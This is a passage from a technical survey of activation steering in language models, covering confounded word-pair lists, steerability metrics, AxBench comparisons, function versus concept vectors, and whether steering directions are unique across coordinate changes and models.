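This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. The clue-based vector averaged three contrasts, between "honest" and each of "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep", while the comparison vector came from a single multiple-choice dataset. The guessing game also has its own version of the answer-letter problem, because the method records the activation when the model is about to write the target word. Making the model talk about the target word is the intended effect for "bank", but an honesty vector could also pick up a tendency to talk about honesty.

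### What word pairs absorb

In the toy model, the ratio-defined direction was perfect because we knew γ_W and γ_Z exactly. In practice, a researcher has to estimate them from a list of word pairs, and mistakes in the list have the same effect as a skewed set of prompts. Suppose half of the pairs in the list for gender also change the language, as "king" and "reine" do. The average difference is then γ_W + 0.5γ_Z = (1, −0.125). If the vocabulary contains each combination of gender and language equally often, multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a vector parallel to (1.3, 0.4), the same direction as the mean difference from the skewed texts.

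That mistake would be obvious with language, but less visible features can also affect the direction, such as the change of first letter that Nguyen and Leng noticed in "king" and "queen". Averaging over more pairs reduces the effect of such a feature but doesn't remove it. With the 11 gender pairs that Park, Choe and Veitch used, a peculiarity of one pair still contributes one eleventh of its size to the average, and the inverse covariance can magnify it.

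Features that recur throughout a list are a bigger problem, because adding pairs doesn't dilute them. Word frequency is a plausible example. If the female word is usually rarer than the male one, as "actress" is compared with "actor", the average difference will also include the difference between common and rare words. Requiring each word to be a single token also makes the list less representative, because tokenizers tend to split rare words.

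A word list for English ⇒ German can also pick up capitalisation, because German capitalises its nouns. *When Language Representations Interact* interprets systematic departures from right angles as residual association between concepts, but for German and capitalisation such a departure could come from the choice of words. A list of only verbs and adjectives, which German does not normally capitalise, would help to show whether it did.

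Researchers can check for these features before generating any text. For a vector added to the final activation, they can calculate how much it raises the log-odds of the rarer word in pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". The average rise measures how far the vector favors rare words, and pairs such as "king" and "King" can be used in the same way to test for capitalization. This check would have been useful for the LLaMA-2 gender vector, which changed whether "Queen" or "queen" was more likely after "Long live the". It also works for mean differences and probes if researchers add them at the last layer. But it can't detect a change in topic or tone that no list of word pairs captures.

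Ambiguous words cause a different kind of error, because a word has one unembedding vector for all its meanings. *AutoLexSteer* reports a related example with input vectors, which come from the lookup table at the start of the network. The baseline method subtracted the input vector for "treasury" from the one for "bank" and added the result at a middle layer while Llama-3.1-8B completed "The government moved public reserves to the". The model continued with "bank of the river, away from the rising flood." With the clue-based vector, it wrote "bank for safekeeping."

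On prompts that already suggested each of 15 target words, the baseline scored 0.43 out of 2 and the clue-based vector scored 1.28. The baseline also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, by 2.17, compared with 0.19 for the clue-based vector.

The ratio definition uses unembedding vectors and the final activation, so this doesn't test it. By the last layer, the model has already processed the sentence about public reserves. Raising the logit of "bank" there makes the word more likely, and the model can still continue sensibly. The ambiguity matters more when the word is supposed to represent a concept. A finance vector whose word list included "bank" would also make that word more likely in a story about a river.

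### A shared test

None of these experiments compares a mean difference, a probe and a ratio-defined direction under the same confound. One way to do so, based on the toy model, would be to use gender as the target and language as the confound again.

1. Collect texts about men and women in English and French, and sample training sets in which the correlation ρ between gender and language is 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
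2. Compute the mean difference and fit probes with a range of ridge penalties on each set.
3. Compute the ratio-defined direction from lists in which a share q of the gender pairs also change the language in the same direction, with q taking the same four values.
4. Scale every vector so that it raises the log-odds of held-out female words against male ones by 2.
5. Measure the change in the log-odds of French words against English ones and divide it by 2.

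The third step is important for fairness. With a clean word list and skewed texts, the ratio-defined direction would win by construction.

If real activations behaved like the toy model, each method would produce a recognisable pattern of unwanted change at the final layer. The change from the mean difference would equal ρ. A low-noise probe would give the same nonzero value at every ρ, while a probe with a larger penalty would give a value that rises with ρ. The ratio-defined direction would give q at every ρ. Departures from these patterns would also be informative. For example, if the mean difference changed the language log-odds even at ρ = 0, the effects of gender and language on the activation would not simply add up.

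Measuring log-odds at the final layer favors the ratio definition, which is stated in terms of those same log-odds. The experiment should therefore also steer at a middle layer, using the average gradient of the gender log-odds instead of the ratio-defined direction, and count how often the generated text switches language. The average gradient is computed from prompts as well as words, so a skewed set of texts could affect it too. The toy model does not predict how much.

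## How steering holds up in prompts the vector was not built from

Even a vector with no confounds can fail on a new prompt, because the later layers may respond to it differently there. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens to mean-difference vectors and introduced steerability, a measure of success that later studies adopted.

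### Steerability

Suppose a model has to answer a question with A or B, and one of the two options shows the behavior of interest. Let y₊ be the letter of that option and y₋ the other letter. When a researcher adds a vector at strength α, the log-odds of the desired answer are

m(α) = log [P(y₊ | x) / P(y₋ | x)].

Tan and colleagues compute m as a difference of logits, which is equivalent. They average it over many questions at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. The strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

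s = Σ α m(α) / 7.

Mean-difference vectors are computed from activations, but researchers who report steerability judge them by an output probability ratio. Unlike the ratio definition, steerability does not measure how steering changes other ratios.

The slope for a whole dataset is the average of the slopes for its questions, so it can hide large differences between them. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the dataset has a respectable steerability of 1, even though the vector makes the desired answer less likely for half the questions.

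### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues used contrastive activation addition to steer Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about a model's personality or goals. Within every dataset, slopes varied widely from question to question. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, and Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable. In some, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one below zero.

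We would expect a share near one half from a vector that has no consistent effect on the behavior, but we would also get it from any vector added to the final activation. There, the slope is v·(γ("A") − γ("B")) for every question whose desired answer is A and the negative of that for every question whose desired answer is B. If A and B are the desired answer equally often, the dataset's steerability is zero for any vector. Steering can only work on these questions if the vector is added early enough for later layers to combine it with the options in the prompt and determine which letter should become more likely.

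Those layers don't do this equally well for every question. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the desired answer, so the letter's effect should have largely cancelled out of the vector. Even so, questions about corrigibility were easier to steer when the desired answer was B, and those in a dataset about self-awareness were easier when it was A. In datasets with yes-or-no options, steering was also generally easier when the desired answer was "Yes". These factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

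This bias comes from how the model responds to the vector, and that response depends on the context. The vector was built from balanced data, so balancing the training prompts can't remove the bias. The previous section described a different bias, where an unbalanced dataset put the answer letter into the vector.

### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with an added instruction. For a dataset about whether the model thinks people are watching it, the instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. In two of the four tests, they built the vector from ordinary prompts and added an instruction for or against the behavior to the user's message during testing. In the other two, they built it with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior and tested it with a user instruction that did the opposite.

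Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But average steerability was lower under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen. Rank correlation measures only how well the datasets kept their order, so it can be high even if every vector has less effect.

Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. The correlation between the gap in unsteered log-odds and the share of steerability retained was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The relationship is weak but inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model where it doesn't already behave as they would like.

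Datasets that were more steerable in one model tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, which raises the question of whether researchers can recognise a steerable dataset in advance.

### Agreement and separation

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined activations to find out why steering is unreliable. They tested 36 datasets of the same kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

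Two measurements predicted which datasets would do well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the mean difference m and the individual differences dᵢ that go into it. The other is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along m, relative to their spread:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along the vector. Higher values of either went with larger average effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way.

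In the six most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis, steering raised the log-odds by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on how he wrote the training prompts. This multiplies the odds by 8 to 23. Steering still moved the log-odds the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. In the six least steerable datasets, it did so on about half, and for some kinds of prompt the average effect was negative.

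He also compared the length of a typical difference with the length of the mean. The ratio was around 2 in the most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length L, their average cosine with m would be ‖m‖/L, so these ratios would correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even the most steerable datasets are therefore far from the ideal case, in which every pair differs by the same vector.

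When differences disagree, they cancel, which shortens their mean. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its own length, so the datasets with low agreement were also steered with shorter vectors. This explains part of the link between agreement and effect size, but it can't easily explain why more questions moved the wrong way, since shortening a vector doesn't change the sign of its effect.

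Separation is harder to interpret when the direction comes from a probe. Braun fitted two linear classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, to the activations. In his examples, they almost completely separated the positive activations from the negative ones, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. But he fitted and tested them on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries, so a near-perfect split was to be expected.

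### More agreement without better steering

A natural way to try to improve a vector is to write prompts whose differences agree more. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, which used different combinations of an appended answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. They tested all the vectors on the same plain questions, so six of the seven prompt types contained text that the test questions lacked.

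The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built from two kinds of prompt on the same dataset. All seven still had a positive effect on average, and none clearly did better than the others. This is encouraging for transfer, because a vector from prompts full of instructions and examples worked about as well on a bare question as one from bare questions did. According to Braun, mostly the same datasets were steerable across the kinds of prompt, but the individual questions that were steerable varied much more, and some pairs even gave opposite rankings of the questions.

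Adding instructions made the differences agree more. When the prompts had an instruction but no answer letter, vectors from small samples already had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the vector from the full dataset. Yet steering didn't improve. A likely reason is that every positive prompt in a dataset contained the same instruction, so all the differences shared whatever that instruction contributed to the activation, whether or not it was relevant to the behavior. Directional agreement can therefore help compare behaviors when the prompts follow the same template, but it is a poor guide to which template to use.

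### A signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six newer models and 38 datasets: 26 about personality, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖m‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋),

where tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. They computed it on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half, at many layers. The table shows the correlation of each predictor with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

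| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |

With all models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for 58% of its variance. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer differences. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.56 with the dataset control, so the ratio is better at identifying extreme cases than at ordering the ones in between.

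To find out why it works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations as sums of random features, one of which was the target, so they knew the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the true direction, and only −0.33 with the number of other active features. This suggests that steering fails where the mean difference misses the behavior's direction. However, the artificial data have a single true direction by construction, and real behaviors may not have one.

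Vector length complicates this study as well. ‖m‖² is the numerator of the ratio, and steerability is the slope per multiple of m, so a longer vector tends to raise both. For the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested ‖m‖² and the variances separately. The full ratio predicted steerability better in most of the models, so length does not fully explain the relationship. A stricter test would scale all the vectors to the same length before steering.

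These predictors take little compute, and researchers can use them to spot datasets that are unlikely to produce a useful vector. But both groups tested them only on mean differences and multiple-choice questions, and neither tested whether they predict which vectors will still work when the instructions, language or format change.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Changing a prompt's format can weaken steering far more than adding an instruction. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals, past tenses and translations. They wrote prompts for each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, each in a small version and a version with at least 70 billion parameters.

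They built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads. For a function vector, they chose heads by their effect on the output. They scrambled the examples in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For a concept vector, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, whatever their format. In both cases, the vector for a relation and format is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two sets of top 50 heads had only one head in common.

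The test prompts mixed examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation, and steering was meant to make the model follow the relation instead of translating. One antonym prompt ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the first part of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability from each antonym vector.

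| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector was stronger than the concept vector when the formats matched. When built from French prompts, it produced French antonyms, and when built from multiple-choice prompts, it produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. These examples come from one prompt, but the broader results were similar. Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles across formats. They usually gave larger gains than concept vectors in the matching format but lost more in the others. Function vectors built from Spanish prompts steered toward French translations nearly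 as much as those built from French prompts, so they seem to contain something like "answer in a foreign language".

Opiełka and colleagues take this as evidence that the parts of a model that drive its answers are distinct from those that represent a relation abstractly. But format may leak into their vectors for a simpler reason. The vectors are averages with nothing subtracted, so they keep everything that multiple-choice prompts have in common. A mean difference between two relations in the same format would cancel these shared features. A useful test would be to measure how much of the gap between formats remains after that subtraction.

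The concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples, so they could strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but could not introduce one. A researcher who picks the vector with the largest effect in one format may find that it fails in others, while the most consistent vector may have too little effect.

### AxBench

None of the studies above compares mean differences with probes. The largest direct comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark that RePS and CCS later used. It covers 500 concepts at two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Every method had 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and the steering test used instructions from a separate collection.

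The benchmark measures both detection and steering. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The texts without the concept included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense. Steering scores range from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
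|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained on likelihood | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detecting concepts, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Similarly, for sparse autoencoders, choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both tasks, did well on both.

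The weaker methods' steering scores overstate their effect, because even unsteered answers sometimes contain a concept by chance. Xenos and colleagues measured a score of about 0.16 for unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts. Their models and setup differed from the original ones, but if the original baseline was similar, the probe did worse than no steering.

The benchmark's way of setting the strength may have put the probe at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues scaled every direction to length one, then multiplied it by a chosen factor and by the largest dot product between the direction and any activation in the detection data. The birth-year experiments showed that a probe can point along directions in which activations hardly vary. Its largest dot product would then be small, and so would the added vector. That could account for some of the gap, although Im and Li set the strength differently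 and also found that probes usually steered worse.

Training details can matter more than the type of method. The vector trained on likelihood averaged 0.026 in this comparison, while the later RePS study got about 0.65 with the same kind of objective on the same models and layers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) likewise found that the training objective has a large effect on AxBench scores. A low score for one implementation is therefore weak evidence against other methods in its category.

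### Newer results on AxBench

Prompting no longer always outperforms steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced a method that learns a direction at every layer and a rule for how strongly to push at each token. The method scored higher than prompting at layer 20 on both Gemma models because its answers contained more of the concept, but on the smaller model they became noticeably less relevant to the question. Steering with sparse autoencoders has also improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features with labelled data and tuned the strength separately for each one, which brought the scores close to those of a common fine-tuning method but still below those of prompting. They point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions.

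Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, used AxBench concepts to test how steering carries over to other languages. They compared 23 methods, including mean differences and probes, on the same two Gemma models. As in the RePS study, both responses in each training pair answered the same instruction. They chose a strength for each method on English prompts and kept it for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Their measure of transfer is

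(average gain in the four other languages) / (gain in English),

where the gain is the improvement in the AxBench score over the unsteered model.

The steered models often expressed the concept as strongly in the other languages as in English, but their answers became less relevant and less fluent. A test that measured only the concept would have missed this. Yang and colleagues also found that methods with trained interventions tended to balance the concept against side effects better than methods without training. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere.

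It is unclear how far these rankings apply to other concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench takes its concepts from sparse-autoencoder features, often very narrow ones, and samples its prompts at random instead of designing them to test each concept. The ranking does seem to hold when answers must meet a minimum quality. Xenos and colleagues found the same order among their methods at every quality threshold that left enough concepts to compare.

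### Seven directions that did not improve correctness

So far, every target has been a behavior, a topic or a relation between words. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to steer a 2.6-billion-parameter model towards correct answers. Unusually, the model runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe on its activations could predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the model would answer a logic question correctly, with a score of 0.758 (guessing scores 0.5).

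Kirin chose the direction in seven ways:

- a probe's weights;
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers;
- a rescaled version of the probe direction;
- the gradient of a probe's score;
- a small trained network derived from a classifier;
- one trained to raise the logit of the correct answer;
- one trained by reinforcement learning to earn a reward for the whole response.

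None of these steering methods consistently improved success on new questions. Steering changed the model's output for about 32 tokens, but not in the intended direction. The network trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

With samples this small, the experiment can't rule out a modest gain. The steering directions also came from older probes, not from the one that predicted success so early. Still, directions from all three families, including one trained on output probabilities, failed in the same way, which suggests that correctness may be a bad target for a fixed vector. The right answer is "True" for some logic questions and "False" for others, so a constant push towards particular words can't help with both. No vector added to the final activation can steer A-or-B questions for the same reason.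 A vector could only help by improving the reasoning itself, but a probe that predicts success may be detecting something else, such as the difficulty of the question.

### Where ratio-defined directions are missing

None of these comparisons includes ratio-defined directions. Tan, Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai used only mean differences. Tan and colleagues explain that a mean difference comes with a natural length, while other methods would need separate tuning. AxBench and Yang and colleagues' study include vectors trained on output probabilities, and Kirin trained a direction on the correct answer's logit, but none of these had to leave other ratios unchanged. The direct evidence for steering with ratio-defined directions still comes mainly from next-word tests, such as the 15 "king" prompts, and the later tests on word categories.

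If a vector added to the final activation raises a word pair's log-odds after one prompt, the theory implies that it raises them by the same amount after every prompt, so no prompt can be anti-steerable. It is still unknown whether the text that follows is good, and whether anything similar holds at middle layers, where most of the experiments above took place.

Opiełka and colleagues' tasks would be a good place to test this, because plurals, verb forms and translation all have word pairs. Suppose the model is about to translate "book" as "livre", and a researcher adds a ratio-defined vector for singular ⇒ plural. In theory, the vector should raise the odds of "books" against "book" and of "livres" against "livre", while leaving the odds between English and French unchanged. The model would then probably write "livres". That study's scoring would count this as a failure because the expected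 answer is "books", even though it is exactly right by the ratio definition. To get "books", the researcher would have to add a second vector for French ⇒ English. A fair comparison would therefore need to score grammatical form and language separately, and leave out the multiple-choice version, in which the answer is a letter and has no plural.

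## Whether a direction is unique, and whether it carries over to another model

Two language models can give the same probability to every word after every prompt and still store different activations. To build such a pair, take any invertible matrix A. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every final activation λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. All the logits stay the same:

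(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ.

The numbers in a steering vector depend partly on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's outputs. Ideally, the effect of steering would not depend on that choice.

### Changing coordinates

A mean difference m is a difference between averages of activations, so it changes as they do, to A⁻ᵀm. A word-pair difference γ_W changes to Aγ_W. The covariance matrix Cov(γ) changes to A Cov(γ)Aᵀ, so the estimate of the ratio-defined direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, becomes

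(A Cov(γ)Aᵀ)⁻¹Aγ_W = A⁻ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

The formula thus starts from a vector that changes as unembedding vectors do and produces one that changes as activations do. Least squares does the reverse. A probe's weights are w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and c is their covariance with the concept. In the new coordinates they become

(A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹)⁻¹A⁻ᵀc = AΣ⁻¹c = Aw.

Replacing each activation λ with A⁻ᵀλ and each unembedding vector γ with Aγ, where A is an invertible matrix, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A probe with weights w gives the same results after this change if its weights become Aw, since (Aw)·(A⁻ᵀλ) = w·λ. But adding those weights to an activation can have a different effect than before. For two words whose unembedding vectors differ by Δ, the log-odds used to change by w·Δ and now change by (Aw)·(AΔ) = wᵀAᵀAΔ. Adding the mean difference m has the same effect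 as before, since m becomes A⁻ᵀm and (A⁻ᵀm)·(AΔ) = m·Δ.

The earlier toy model with skewed texts shows how large the difference can be. Its word-pair differences were (1, −0.75) for gender and (0, 1.25) for language. Suppose we multiply the second entry of every unembedding vector by a constant and divide the second entry of every activation by the same constant. The table shows how much each steering vector then changes the French log-odds for every unit it adds to the female log-odds.

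| Constant | Word-pair difference or low-noise probe | Mean difference | Ratio-defined direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.15 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean difference still steers language along with gender, because the texts were skewed, but the error is the same in every row.

Such changes are possible in real models. The final normalisation in LLaMA-2 ends by multiplying each entry of the activation by a learned number. Doubling one of those numbers and halving the matching entry of every unembedding vector leaves the outputs unchanged.

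Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can turn probe weights into steering vectors consistently in all coordinates. A linear rule fails when every activation is doubled, because this doubles the steering vector but halves the probe's weights. Given half the weights, the rule returns half the vector instead of twice the vector. A conversion needs extra information, which a covariance matrix can supply. Cov(γ)⁻¹ converts word-pair differences, and Σ converts probe weights in the correction by Haufe and colleagues.

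PCA and ridge probes depend on the coordinates too, because variance and length both change with the units. When the coordinates change, a ridge probe with no penalty transforms as unembedding vectors do. With a very large penalty, its direction transforms as activations do, and with a penalty in between, it transforms in neither way. SAND, the sum of normalised differences, depends on the coordinates if the differences are normalised by ordinary length, but not if length is measured with Cov(γ), as in Nguyen and Leng's variant.

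### How much freedom a real model has

This objection to probes is weaker at the middle layers. Each layer begins by dividing the activation by its overall size. Stretching a single entry would change that size by a different amount in each context, so no adjustment of the weights could compensate. In a LLaMA-style model, the weights can compensate for a rotation of all the activations, but this rotates probe weights and mean differences in the same way. Adding a probe's weights at these layers therefore has a well-defined effect, though often a poor one.

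The weights of an attention head can be changed much more freely. Yao and colleagues point out that in standard attention, we can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix Λ and its key matrix by Λ⁻ᵀ without changing the model's outputs. This can change the angles between key vectors, so those angles are not a property of what the model computes. The same argument applies to a head's value and output matrices, with Λ for one and Λ⁻¹ for the other. So the objection applies in full to adding probe weights to a single head's output before the output matrix.

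Yao and colleagues accept that a model's geometry is a fact about that model, but say that researchers must show that it is stable across seeds and training runs before claiming anything more general. A fact about one model might be enough for steering, because people steer one model with one set of weights.

### Models with identical outputs

So far we have changed the coordinates deliberately. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) instead start with two models that have identical outputs and ask how different their final activations and unembedding vectors can be.

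The simplest case needs two assumptions. Both models have the same number of dimensions, d, and at least one of them is diverse, which means that its final activations span all d dimensions and so do the differences between its unembedding vectors. Choose d words whose differences from some reference word are linearly independent in the diverse model, and make those differences the columns of a matrix G. Let G̃ be the matrix for the same words in the other model, which has final activations λ̃(x). Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every context x,

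Gᵀλ(x) = G̃ᵀλ̃(x), and hence λ(x) = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G̃ᵀλ̃(x).

One fixed matrix therefore turns the second model's activations into the first's. The diversity condition makes this matrix invertible, and its inverse transpose turns the second model's differences between unembedding vectors into the first's. The two models' representations can then differ only by a change of coordinates like those above.

If the diversity condition fails, activations can contain parts that never affect the output. For example, if all unembedding vectors have the same third entry, the third entry of the activation could be any function of the context. A probe might read a concept from that entry perfectly, and a mean difference might include it, but adding to it would not change the output. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have identical outputs exactly when the parts of their vectors that do affect the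 output are related by invertible linear maps satisfying a matching condition. This holds even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

One linear property concerns a question added to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if its activation after the text and question is an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) of its activation after the text alone, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. If the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the output, then either every model with the same outputs has it or none does. A linear probe for the answer exists under the same conditions.

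A similar rule determines when word differences are parallel. Within the part that affects the output, "easy" and "easiest" differ in the same direction as "lucky" and "luckiest" if and only if the log-odds of one pair are a constant multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. This supports defining directions by probability ratios, because parallelism then depends on the model's output probabilities rather than on how it stores its vectors. Outside that part, the differences can point in any direction. Marconato and colleagues note that PCA plots of real models often show parallel differences anyway, which suggests either that real models satisfy the diversity condition or that something about training keeps the irrelevant parts small.

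The theorem requires exactly equal outputs, which two separately trained models will not have. It gives no bound for models whose outputs are close, assumes a shared vocabulary, and covers only the final layer.

### Adding random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering vectors are far from unique. Let v be a steering vector applied to an activation at a middle layer, and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to that activation. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the logits by the same amount, at least for small steering strengths. If any nonzero v₀ satisfies this equation, infinitely many do, and we cannot determine from outputs alone which vector represents the concept.

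That argument is correct, but its importance depends on how many such vectors exist. At the final layer, v₀ would have to be orthogonal to every difference between unembedding vectors, and in a diverse model only the zero vector is. At a middle layer, a model has many more logits than activation entries, so again there may be no nonzero v₀ that satisfies the condition exactly. A vector that works for every prompt must also satisfy J(x)v₀ = 0 for every x.

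Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of this null space from the variation in activations over 200 prompts. They found appreciable variation along about 60 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treated the rest as having no effect on the output. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most directions would have shown no variation in any case. Adding a vector along a direction in which activations don't vary may also still change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matched the null space of J(x).

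Their main experiment used mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they steered with the vector v, then with v plus a random vector orthogonal to it, and scored both sets of outputs with classifiers. Across ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold under which they considered an effect negligible.

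The random vectors had length one, while v was an unscaled mean difference. If v had length 10, adding such a vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, too little to expect a large effect. A separate test used random vectors as long as v and measured distances between logits. If these vectors lay in the null space, adding them would not have changed the logits. Adding the random vector moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering with v had in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama.

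Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that replacing v with an unrelated random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding the orthogonal vector did. Geometry alone predicts this, because adding a vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing v with an unrelated vector of length L moves it by about √2 L. If all directions affected the logits equally, the effect of adding would be about 0.71 times the effect of replacing. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

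So these random directions affect the output but mostly leave the trait unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest this too, comparing the random part to turbulence in a steady wind. Many vectors can therefore have the same effect on formality but different effects on the rest of the output. The ratio definition can distinguish these vectors, which a formality classifier can't, provided that their other effects change the odds the definition requires to stay fixed.

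In another test, they compared v with v plus a random vector on prompts like those used to build v, and found differences of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these differences to noisier classifier scores. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make a given difference look smaller.

### Mean differences and principal components

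Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each mean difference with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the classifier scores under the two vectors never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the scores differed by 0.19. They describe those two vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions.

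The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because a vector and its negative lie along the same line of greatest variance. With the opposite sign, the cosine would have been +0.54, making this the most similar pair in the experiment. The sign still matters for steering. If the sentiment vector raised the score, a vector partly opposed to it should have lowered the score. The scores barely differed, but weak steering would explain that as easily as equivalence would.

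The comparison doesn't settle this, because it gives no scores for the unsteered model. At a steering strength of zero, any two vectors would pass the test perfectly. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shifted behavior, but to establish equivalence they would need to show that both vectors raised each trait's score over the unsteered model by similar amounts.

### Vectors from different training runs

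In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that several vectors can have the same effect. They trained steering vectors in Gemma 3 12B to give meaning to made-up names. One task was to learn which city "City 12345" stood for from its distances to other cities. Another was to learn what a function with a random six-letter name did from examples of its inputs and outputs. They added the vector only at the made-up name. The model could often use that meaning to answer questions unlike those in training, such as requests to describe the function in words.

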